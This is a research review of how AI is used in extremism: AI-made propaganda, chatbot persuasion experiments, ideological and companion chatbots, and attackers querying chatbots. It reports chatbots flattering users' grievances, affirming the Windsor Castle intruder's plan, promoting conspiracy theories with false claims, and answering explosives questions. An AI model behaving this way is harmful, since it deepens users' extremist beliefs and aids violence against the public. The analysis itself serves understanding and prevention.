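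Songs used to be among the harder kinds of propaganda to make because they required musicians and a recording. Of the 883 German posts, 102 were AI-generated far-right music videos. In Britain, people used the song generator Suno to make xenophobic songs after a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. VOX-Pol's *Understanding How AI Fuels the Creation and Spread of Extremist Music* cites a Guardian report that Suno songs in Facebook groups may have contributed to the riots that followed. Their contribution is uncertain because the songs appeared during a surge of anger that had many other causes.

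### Posting in many versions

Platforms recognise much known terrorist material by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a shared list. Yeo warns that propagandists could overwhelm the list by using AI to make endless slightly different copies of one file. The argument rests on a 2023 briefing about what the technology would allow, and there is little evidence that anyone has done this on a large scale.

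Islamic State supporters have started to restyle whole videos. Researchers at ISD followed one TikTok account that posted 25 anime versions of the group's official propaganda between June and August 2026. The cartoons seemed to get past moderation, but the researchers could not establish why.

Distributing material still takes human effort. AfD politicians ask supporters to like and share their videos, and to download and re-upload them so that the clips survive if TikTok removes the original account. Islamic State supporters buy or hijack channels that already have many subscribers. Ayad's study of the group's supporters found 350 accounts on Facebook alone, and some of the group's influencers drew more engagement than ISD had previously recorded. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from weaker moderation, how the platforms work or new tactics. One video with more than 77,000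 views showed only a fighter talking to the camera.

Yeo predicts that AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own, will take over much of this work by running false accounts and contacting likely sympathisers.

### The same tools in different milieus

Czerwinsky and Macdonald compare four milieus in *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* (2026), a joint report with the Christchurch Call Foundation. Their examples show how much the pictures differ between milieus.

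Jihadists who made AI images mostly avoided faces and gore. They favoured lions, lion cubs and horses, which recall well-known phrases from official Islamic State propaganda. They usually added a *nasheed*, a religious chant, so that supporters would interpret the picture correctly. Without it, most outsiders would see an ordinary picture of a lion. Other images showed masked fighters, armed horsemen or men at prayer.

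Far-right AI propaganda often depicted the movement's own killers. One image showed the Christchurch mosque attacker riding a child's pink bicycle, and others showed far-right attackers dancing or working as DJs. Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that these banal scenes play down the violence and numb viewers to it. The humour also makes the material harder for platforms to detect. Some of it received thousands of reactions on TikTok.

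Nihilistic communities shared crude memes too, but many of the people making them were fans of particular killers. *Close to the Edge*, a report by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, describes AI videos that these communities posted between November 2025 and April 2026, mainly on TikTok and X. Many came from the True Crime Community, a loose fandom whose members are mostly non-violent but include people who admire school shooters. The makers relied heavily on OpenAI's video generator, Sora, until the company announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. Some had already begun moving to other American and Chinese tools.

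Their videos re-enacted school shootings with water pistols, surrounded killers with smiling children, and gave them endearing habits or romances with one another. Some viewers said that this made the killers feel "real". Other videos mocked attackers who had killed few people or none, or ridiculed victims of murder and sexual abuse. Some fandom members are minors who were children, or not yet born, when the attacks that interest them took place. Graphika gives examples rather than totals, so its report shows the range of these videos better than their volume.

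These differences reflect what each milieu wants from a picture. A jihadist image reminds believers of promises they already know, and it has to be acceptable to them, since they may condemn its maker for drawing a face. A far-right joke can spread beyond committed supporters, and anyone who shares it can claim to have meant nothing by it. Nihilistic fans have little or no doctrine to pass on. They are drawn to the killer himself, and AI gives them new scenes with him long after his death or imprisonment.

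Other researchers see more similarity between groups. In *An ‘Ode to Violence’*, Lucini (2026) examined how far-right users, the True Crime Community and jihadist supporters used Viggle, an app that can make the person in a photograph dance. All three made videos of famous attackers dancing, often at the scene of the attack and beside the number of people killed. Lucini concludes that all three used the app to glorify violence in a way that appeals to young people. The videos left out the attackers' ideology, but when viewers asked about it in the comments, other users directed them to more information.

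Lucini's search method explains part of the disagreement. He found attackers by searching for their names in an app built for animating people, which would never have turned up a lion or a prayer scene. But the method cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the jihadist videos he found showed human faces, including that of the Islamic State executioner known as "Jihadi John".

### "Slop jihad"

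ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) applies the word "slop", the common name for low-quality AI material produced in bulk with little effort, to jihadist propaganda. Over six months, researchers searched TikTok for the names of attackers and ideologues and for related hashtags. They found 150 videos from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. After they had watched five such videos, TikTok began recommending similar ones without further searches.

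The makers used formats that were already popular. During the football World Cup, many people used a template to place themselves in a stadium crowd, and the makers used it to place terrorists there. They also made dance videos and anime versions of official propaganda. The most popular subject was Zahran Hashim, the preacher behind the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed 269 people. One video showed him at a football match beside the Christchurch murderer. Every video in the sample featured an attacker or ideologue, as expected from the search terms, so the study cannot measure how much jihadist AI material still avoids showing faces.

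ISD divides the makers into three groups. Some support Islamic State or al-Qaeda and want to carry official material to new audiences. Others are fans of mass killers who admire jihadists for attacking Christians, partly as revenge for attacks on Muslims such as the one in Christchurch. A third group has no fixed loyalty and uses the violence to provoke people and attract attention. All three groups share one another's videos. One series depicted a victim of an Islamic State massacre in Iraq on a packet of crisps.

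This helps resolve the disagreement with Czerwinsky and Macdonald. People who admire a jihadist's death toll without accepting his theology have no religious reason to avoid showing his face. Some committed supporters have also dropped the rule against showing faces, since ISD attributes a cartoon of Islamic State's late spokesman to them. Jihadist organisations have called AI use an obligation and asked supporters to use it responsibly, but ISD found that younger supporters ignored such guidance.

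The fan material seems to spread more easily than adapted official propaganda. The 150 videos averaged about 36,000 views each, although a few popular ones raised that average, including a stadium video with 187,000. The account that posted 25 anime versions of official propaganda received about 137,000 views, or roughly 5,500 per video. The comparison is rough because one account may be unusual and some viewers will have been hostile or merely curious. Of the 71 accounts, 42 were still active on 2 September 2026, but all had disappeared by 8 September, the day ISD published its findings.

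Some slop is made by people even further removed from extremist organisations. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes TikTok cartoons in which fruit and vegetables mutilate and kill one another. A few copy the opening of official Islamic State videos, and in one a carrot "caliph" promises his army that the Carrot State will rise again. Others refer to the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division or to nihilistic networks. The makers need only a free account on a video generator. Pugnana accepts that they are not committed supporters of the movements they imitate, but thinks the cartoons can lead young viewers towards real extremist material. Her evidence is that commenters explained where the imagery came from. This shows that the information was available, but not how many viewers followed it up.

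### Anti-immigrant pictures, parties and influencers

The far-right imagery with the largest audiences often shows immigrants, and it can spread very quickly after a crime. Less than three hours after the Southport murders, an account on X posted an AI image of men in traditional Muslim dress with knives outside Parliament, beside a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. According to CREST, it received about 900,000 views. An anti-immigration group on Facebook used another AI image, of a large crowd at a war memorial, to invite people to a rally in Middlesbrough.

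Some propaganda images are real photographs altered with AI. After Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026, pictures spread on social media that seemed to show migrants gathering among rubbish and graffiti at Budapest landmarks. In *Synthetic images of migrants in European capital stoke division online*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Lee (2026) found that someone had made them by using AI to alter real photographs of the landmarks. A familiar building makes a false scene easier to believe, and the maker only has to add the people, rubbish and graffiti.

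Parties now routinely use such scenes in their publicity. The AfD's first AI image appeared on the Facebook page of one of its members of parliament in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. By October 2024 the party's accounts were publishing more than 50 AI posts a month in the sample that Hiller and Maristany de las Casas collected. The images typically showed blond, blue-eyed Germans under threat from immigrants. Posts calling for "remigration", the mass deportation of ethnic minorities whatever their legal status, drew some of the highest engagement. The party still relied on professionals, and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that it often had a media agency owned by a well-known far-right activist produce its AI material.

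Kruschinski and Votta ran an automatic detector over Facebook and Instagram posts from 37 German parties in the four weeks before the February 2025 election, and trained coders checked the results. They found nearly 1,000 AI images and videos from about 400 accounts. Small parties used AI at a higher rate than large ones. Among the large parties, only the AfD made extensive use of photorealistic pictures, portrayals of criminals and a negative tone, and it disclosed its use of AI less often than its mainstream rivals.

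AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that AI material, including cartoons with anti-immigrant messages, was increasingly replacing human-made campaign images in France's municipal elections that year. The right and far right used it most, but President Macron's centrist party, Renaissance, was one of the two parties that stood out. The far right adopted these tools early and eagerly, but its lead over other parties may shrink as the tools become a normal part of campaigning.

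Cheaper AI pictures have not given small parties a bigger share of attention. In the German study, AI posts received more reactions than other posts, but the advantage was the same for large and small parties. The comparison cannot show that AI caused the extra reactions, because campaigns may have used it for their most provocative messages. Counts of likes and comments also don't measure whether any of these pictures changed a vote.

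## Whether AI propaganda and chatbots persuade, recruit or radicalise

Researchers test whether propaganda changes people's minds by asking volunteers for their opinions before and after they read something or talk to a chatbot. Recent experiments show that chatbots can be highly persuasive. But nearly all of these experiments deal with ordinary political questions, and changing one's mind about a tax is a much smaller step than joining Islamic State.

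The debate often conflates four outcomes: changing an opinion, adopting an extremist worldview, joining a group and acting violently. Far fewer people reach the later outcomes, because most people who hold radical views never act on them. The order can vary, since some people join a group through friends and learn its beliefs afterwards. Experiments can measure changes of opinion directly, and studies of conspiracy theories come fairly close to measuring changes of worldview. Researchers cannot ethically try to make volunteers join violent groups, so evidence about the last two outcomes comes from past individual cases.

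### Persuasion in experiments

In an early trial, published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, write new articles making the same claims. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the instructions or removed the weaker articles. The trial measured only people's opinions straight after reading, and results from GPT-3 are a poor guide to current models.

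Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer its reader's objections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris version had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

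*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments that set AI against much stronger human opponents, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

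The advantage seems to come from how much information a chatbot can deliver. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted conversations contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 in restricted ones, and the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims, which helps propagandists, who have no reason to stay accurate.

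The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6p and one with an AI raised it by 21.3p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, so the conversations that change people's views may not be the ones that get them to act. Giving a few pence of unexpected money to a respected charity is also a far smaller commitment than joining a banned organisation.

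Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes a second time. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. People who adopt an extremist worldview usually hold it for much longer than that, so a single conversation is a poor model of how they came to it.

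People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI had no real opinion to change and saw little point in trying. Few people care much when others exercise, so the effect may be weaker for beliefs that matter to someone's identity.

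### Why the effects shrink in daily life

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups that used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points.

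Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into the kind of conversation that persuades. The subject may also have come up so rarely that the covert group had little exposure. But someone obsessed with immigration, or with women who reject him, might raise his subject every day.

Political scientists distinguish between *receiving* a message and *accepting* it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and argue that any comparison with ordinary campaigning must account for both steps. Laboratory studies mostly skip the first step because they pay people to take part. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing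 to talk politics with an AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise expects that the ability to persuade will be hard to turn into influence.

Extremist propagandists therefore face a trade-off between reaching many people and holding their attention. A TikTok cartoon can reach a huge audience, but each viewer watches for only a few seconds. A chatbot can hold someone's attention for a quarter of an hour and answer every objection, but only if that person chooses to talk to it, and those most willing to discuss a neo-Nazi conspiracy theory with one probably believe some of it already.

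*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the laboratory results and finds no evidence of similar effects in the real world. Covert campaigns try to stay hidden, so some influence may have gone unnoticed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, so the lack of visible results is not simply due to a lack of attempts.

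### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

No experiment measures conversion to neo-Nazism or jihadism. Studies of conspiracy theories come closest, because these theories often link a vague grievance to a structured extremist ideology, according to the ISD report *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). Someone who believes that a hidden group runs the world already has an enemy, but may never want to harm anyone.

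In the best-known study, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that participants' belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about a fifth after an AI rebutted it in conversation, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Huxiu mentions that a flaw was found in the team's analysis, which makes later replications more important.

*Just the Facts* (2026) repeated the dialogues with variations to find out why they work. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, and one that announced its intention to persuade lowered it by 9.1. Replies about half the usual length kept most of the effect. The effect collapsed only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade through the number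 of claims they make, and it suggests that persuasion can succeed even when people are aware of the attempt.

The method also works on conspiracy theories about very recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The AI reduced belief even though it had no large body of established evidence to cite, and it relied on facts about the gunman where they were known. Some of the change lasted, and people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second.

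*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the same technique can spread false beliefs. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively. About a quarter of the checkable claims it made while promoting them were false.

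Other results from the experiments make this less alarming. Belief in the theory fell below its starting level after the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and a second conversation corrected the false claims. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but left it largely as effective at debunking them. GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Conversations promoting a theory barely changed participants' mock social media posts, whereas debunking conversations improved them considerably.

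An extremist who runs an open-weight model can leave out the accuracy rule and will not follow the conversation with a correction. He could raise doubts in people who are already undecided. It is less clear whether he could win over firm sceptics, because Costello and colleagues deliberately chose undecided participants. Large shifts towards belief were also rarer than large shifts away from it. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

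The debunking results have encouraged hopes of using chatbots against extremism. A GNET article argues that most people first meet extremist ideas online, long before any support service could reach them. A chatbot might answer a teenager's question about the Great Replacement theory as soon as he asks it. It would probably help less with someone who stays in a movement for friendship or status, which a factual correction does not provide. The experiments have measured only belief, so nobody knows whether such conversations have ever led someone to leave a group.

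### Chatbots built to promote an ideology

The owner of a chatbot can give it a political outlook by choosing its training material or by adding standing instructions that users do not see. Gab, the social network whose founder objected to the liberal slant of existing models, now offers its own chatbot, Arya. For ISD's report, Dukić and colleagues sent prepared messages about Jews, women and migrants to ten chatbots and rated about 1,800 replies for risk. They rated 162 of Arya's 180 replies high-risk, compared with about one in 30 replies from the mainstream chatbots. Across all the chatbots, the riskier replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence.

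Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, tried some chatbots while posing as an ordinary member of the public. One of them "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State", according to TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*. The John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* quotes his description of terrorist chatbots "presented as fun and satirical models" that will promote terrorism if users ask in the right way. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), he examined seven kinds of harm terrorists could do with generative AI and called chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem.

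These tests do not measure how many people use the bots seriously, or what those people believed beforehand. Most Arya users were presumably looking for a right-wing alternative to ChatGPT, and the bot is more likely to supply them with arguments than to convert them. According to Dukić and colleagues, Hall suggested that mainstream chatbots might matter more than purpose-built ones because far more lonely or aggrieved people talk to them.

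### Companions, agreement and the Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, a royal protection officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, masked and carrying a loaded crossbow, near the royal family's private apartments at Windsor Castle. The BBC (2023) reported that he had climbed into the grounds with a rope ladder about two hours earlier, and that he told the officer he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, in which British-commanded troops shot hundreds of Indians. Before the attempt he had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot he called Sarai on the AI companion app Replika. He regarded the chatbot as his girlfriend and discussed his plan with it.

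Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced Chail at the Central Criminal Court on 5 October 2023 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R -v- Chail*, 2023). According to the legal blog ObiterJ (2023), the sentences totalled nine years in custody, for a treason offence, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The judge also gave directions under the Mental Health Act.

Psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about Chail's state of mind. Nigel Blackwood, for the prosecution, told the court that Chail had planned carefully and had no fundamental break with reality, the BBC reported. Christian Brown, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, considered the relationship with Sarai highly relevant to the diagnosis of psychosis. If Brown was right, Chail's attachment to her may have been partly a symptom of the illness, so it is hard to say how much Sarai's replies contributed to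 the attempt.

Researchers also disagree about the chatbot's part. Dukić and colleagues call the case a "paradigmatic example" of how a mainstream companion can contribute to violence. They argue that Sarai never explicitly advocated terrorism, but that its constant affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a belief that the planned killing was morally right. Yeo thinks the chatbot reinforced Chail's desire for revenge but does not see it as the main source of his radicalisation. Yeo's view is easier to support, because the messages can show that Sarai agreed with Chail, but nobody knows what he would have done without it.

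Chatbots often agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so models can learn to match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o after concerns that its agreeableness was reinforcing negative emotions and harmful beliefs.

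Sycophancy differs from the persuasion in the experiments because a chatbot that agrees with a man who hates migrants does not need to change his mind. It may instead make him more certain and spare him the objections he would hear from a friend. Costello and colleagues found signs that such agreement can be attractive. Participants who heard the AI argue for a theory they half believed rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative and gained more trust in AI than those who heard it argue against the theory. Models may also influence users without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, every version of the AI shifted opinions relative to a control group, including one the researchers call non-directive.

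Dukić and colleagues found that mainstream companion apps, which their makers design for emotional attachment, gave uncritical or emotional validation more often than mainstream general-purpose chatbots. A model that had settled into one kind of reply usually kept to it, even when the messages became more serious. Across mainstream systems of both kinds, the average risk score rose slightly as the conversations went on, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. Researchers wrote the messages that the systems were answering.

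*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports a similar exercise on a companion app called Ourdream AI, using simulated users of seven ideologies and companions with three personality types. In 28% of the conversations, the simulated user reached the stage of explicit violence without active discouragement from the companion. Companions with dominant personalities were the riskiest. The companions encouraged accelerationists and Islamists most, and most often tried to calm incels and far-right users. The simulated users were scripted to continue, whereas a real person might get bored, feel ashamed or log off.

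### Forecasts of automated recruitment

Joining a group usually depends on personal contact. Yeo gives the example of Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State in Syria who recruited through Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016. He presented himself as a religious authority but kept an informal tone, and he built an online community around himself. He reportedly helped radicalise people involved in a grenade attack on a bar in Selangor. Yeo expects AI agents to remove the limit on how many people a recruiter can keep in personal contact with at once.

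This remains a forecast, as Yeo reports no evidence that any group has organised the use of chatbots to radicalise people. The closest cases he cites are Chail's and those of two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024, after they had talked extensively with chatbots and pledged allegiance to Islamic State. He thinks the chatbots amplified beliefs the teenagers already held.

Minniti (2025), in *Automated Recruitment*, makes the stronger claim that ISKP uses AI to profile potential recruits and tailor propaganda to them, and that AI is crucial to its recruitment. However, his detailed examples are AI-generated news bulletins about the group's attacks and training courses for its media workers, and he identifies no one who joined because of a bulletin.

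*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst et al., 2026) sets out the most systematic forecast, a framework with four stages. Recommendation systems first expose a user to extreme material. Personalised feeds and swarms of AI accounts then reinforce it by creating a false impression that many people agree. Human peers, bots and AI companions draw the user into a group, and the process may end in violence. The framework combines established research on radicalisation with what AI could do at each stage, so it offers hypotheses more than it describes cases. Milan Obaidi, who worked on the study, said that "AI does not create radicalisation out of the blue" but can strengthen it in people already at risk (University of Copenhagen, 2026).

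An AI agent trying to recruit people would face problems that the persuasion experiments don't test. It would need convincing accounts on platforms that try to block fake ones, and strangers would have to answer it. A willing recruit would eventually have to meet or trust a human member. Violent groups already worry about informers, and recruits would have one more reason to be suspicious if they knew that an unseen "brother" might be a machine. Agents look more useful for finding and sorting possible recruits than for replacing human recruiters like Wanndy.

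### Do chatbots form a radicalising environment?

*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), published by GNET in July 2026, makes the fullest argument that conversation with an ordinary chatbot can radicalise someone without a recruiter. It distinguishes AI as an instrument, which an extremist uses for a purpose, from AI as an environment, which shapes the user's thinking without anyone intending it. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* makes a similar distinction. If AI can radicalise people as an environment, arresting every recruiter would not remove that danger, because it comes from the ordinary design of the product.

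Varga describes five mechanisms. A chatbot agrees with the user's grievances where family or colleagues would object. The user becomes attached to it and trusts it. Extreme statements gradually become normal because each conversation starts where the last one stopped. Nobody else can see what is happening. Finally, the user sees the resulting beliefs as his own because the chatbot has repeated his words and reasoning back to him, so a counsellor has no outside influence to discredit.

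The evidence for the first two mechanisms is fairly good on how chatbots behave and how users feel, but not on how the mechanisms affect extremist belief. The gradual normalisation of extreme statements is plausible and fits the slowly rising risk scores in ISD's tests, but those tests involved no real users. Invisibility is important for the police and explains why nobody intervenes, but it doesn't explain why a person's beliefs change. Varga supports it by noting that someone saw part of the process in every case the authorities have disrupted, but this would be true whatever the cause, because the authorities can only disrupt what somebody notices.

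The idea that people experience beliefs shaped by a machine as their own is the hardest to test. Covert argument by a chatbot had almost no effect in the eight-week experiment, which seems to count against the idea, but that chatbot argued against users' opinions, whereas Varga is concerned with one that agrees. The debunking studies show that people can change their beliefs even when they know an AI is trying to persuade them, so persuasion does not require hidden influence.

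Varga's cases also give less support than their number suggests. He accepts that in several of them, including the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings, the attackers used AI mainly as an instrument, asking it for technical information. His clearest example of AI as an environment is the case of the shooter who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT remembered the shooter's grievances over months and responded with empathy like a trusted friend. Varga acknowledges that the evidence does not prove a single causal pathway. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, because his company develops a system for monitoring conversations with AI.

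Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *CTC Sentinel* (2026) that becoming a terrorist is a social process that varies from person to person, and that technology may help it along but rarely causes it. They accept that a "radicalising chatbot" is conceivable, but find that nobody has shown how to automate such an untidy process. They also object to treating people as passive recipients of propaganda. Early theories of mass communication held that a message acts directly on whoever receives it, like an injection or a magic bullet, but later research on media effects largely discredited that idea. People choose what to pay attention to, interpret it through their existing beliefs and discuss it with others, so most messages have limited effects.

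They also argue that more terrorist slop may make little difference. Generative AI is available to everyone who wants to influence the public, including opponents of terrorism, so extremists' extra output has to compete with everyone else's for attention. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. The popular TikTok videos of terrorists at football matches show that some slop does find an audience, but nobody knows whether the viewers became more extreme.

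Glazzard and colleagues make the stronger case on mass radicalisation and recruitment. Their May 2026 paper came out before the study by Hackenburg and colleagues and the eight-week trial, but the rapid fading of opinion changes and the weak effect of covert persuasion both fit their account. The rarity of attacks fits it too. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and if ordinary conversations often radicalised them, the effect would be hard to miss. No study has shown a chatbot bringing someone into an extremist group without human involvement.

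Their use of limited-effects theory is less convincing for private conversations. The theory developed mainly from research on newspapers, broadcasts and campaigns, which cannot reply to people. Frontier models can, and they shift opinions much more than advertisements do, at least for a while. The theory also assumes that friends and family filter what people see and hear. A lonely person who confides mainly in an AI companion has fewer of these filters, and the companion may partly replace them. Terrorism requires only a few people, and an average effect close to zero across thousands of survey volunteers could hide a strong effect on a few who are isolated in this way.

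Varga's argument is strongest as a warning about people who are isolated, already attracted to violence and attached to a chatbot that seldom disagrees. Researchers would need a comparison to show that the chatbot matters even for them. If AI companies gave them access, researchers could compare the conversations of people who became violent with the conversations of similarly isolated users who did not. They could also repeat the eight-week experiment with a chatbot that agrees with its users about an ordinary grievance, such as an unfair employer, and measure whether they become angrier and more certain than people using one that sometimes objects.

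## The use of AI chatbots in planning attacks

People who have already decided on violence can ask a chatbot practical questions, much as they might use a search engine. Researchers know more about this use than about radicalisation by chatbot, because investigators have recovered the questions several attackers typed. It is much harder to establish whether the answers made those attackers more dangerous than they would have been without AI.

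### Counting the plots

In October 2026, ICCT published one of the few systematic studies of these cases. It covers twelve violent plots that had some support from chatbots, at least eleven of them since the start of 2025. The study includes only plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played a role in preparing an attack, and excludes the much larger group of militants who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

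The geographical rule leaves out several cases that might otherwise qualify. GNET lists a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. A stricter test of motive would shrink the list. Wells (2025) examined attacks in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* and thought it unclear whether at least two of the three were terrorism.

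Chatbots seem to have featured in only a minority of known plots. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025 alone. About half of them failed or were foiled, according to Cook's *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). ICCT's count of plots involving AI covers more countries and almost two years. But the two counts use different definitions, and ICCT can count a plot only after someone discloses that the suspect used AI.

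Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) draws on their own database of that year's cases to describe how plotters used AI. Some learned about subjects ranging from explosives to avoiding detection, some made pictures of the attack they were planning, and others refined their tactics by asking a chatbot for guidance one step at a time. Websites and videos already cover much of what the first group wanted to learn. The conversations differ more from using a search engine, because a user can describe his own situation and ask again when an answer does not fit.

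According to HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, the confirmed cases of people using chatbots to plan attacks between January 2025 and early 2026 span several countries, ideologies and methods of attack. This variety would be expected if plotters used chatbots for the same reason as other people, because they are convenient.

### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala

The man who set off the explosion in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 was a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier. *The Radicalization Pipeline We Are Not Talking About*, a blog post by the security consultancy Redland Strategies, reports that he used a chatbot to research explosives and find local firearms retailers. The retailers could have been found with any search engine. His questions about explosives are more worrying, but general information on that subject is also online, and he probably knew more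 about weapons than most people who ask such questions.

The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 died by suicide in the attack, and the man who bombed a Palm Springs fertility clinic four months later also died in his. GNET includes Palm Springs among the confirmed cases in which an extremist discussed planning with generative AI. According to Varga's GNET review, the bomber's questions were mainly technical. Most of what the public knows about either man's questions comes from investigators, and because both men are dead, that account will not be tested at a trial of either attacker.

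Wells reports that the 16-year-old attacker in Pirkkala used generative AI both to draft his manifesto and to prepare for the stabbings. A search engine could not have written the manifesto. But a manifesto helps an attacker gain attention rather than injure people, and stabbing classmates requires little technical knowledge. The 16-year-old does seem to have wanted notoriety. Cook reports that he allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack on Snapchat and asked for someone to save the video.

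His motive is disputed. Cook cites an EU document on nihilistic violence that records no political motive, whereas Baumgartner sees misogyny. If the EU document is right, a dataset limited to ideological violence might have to exclude one of the best-known cases of AI-assisted planning.

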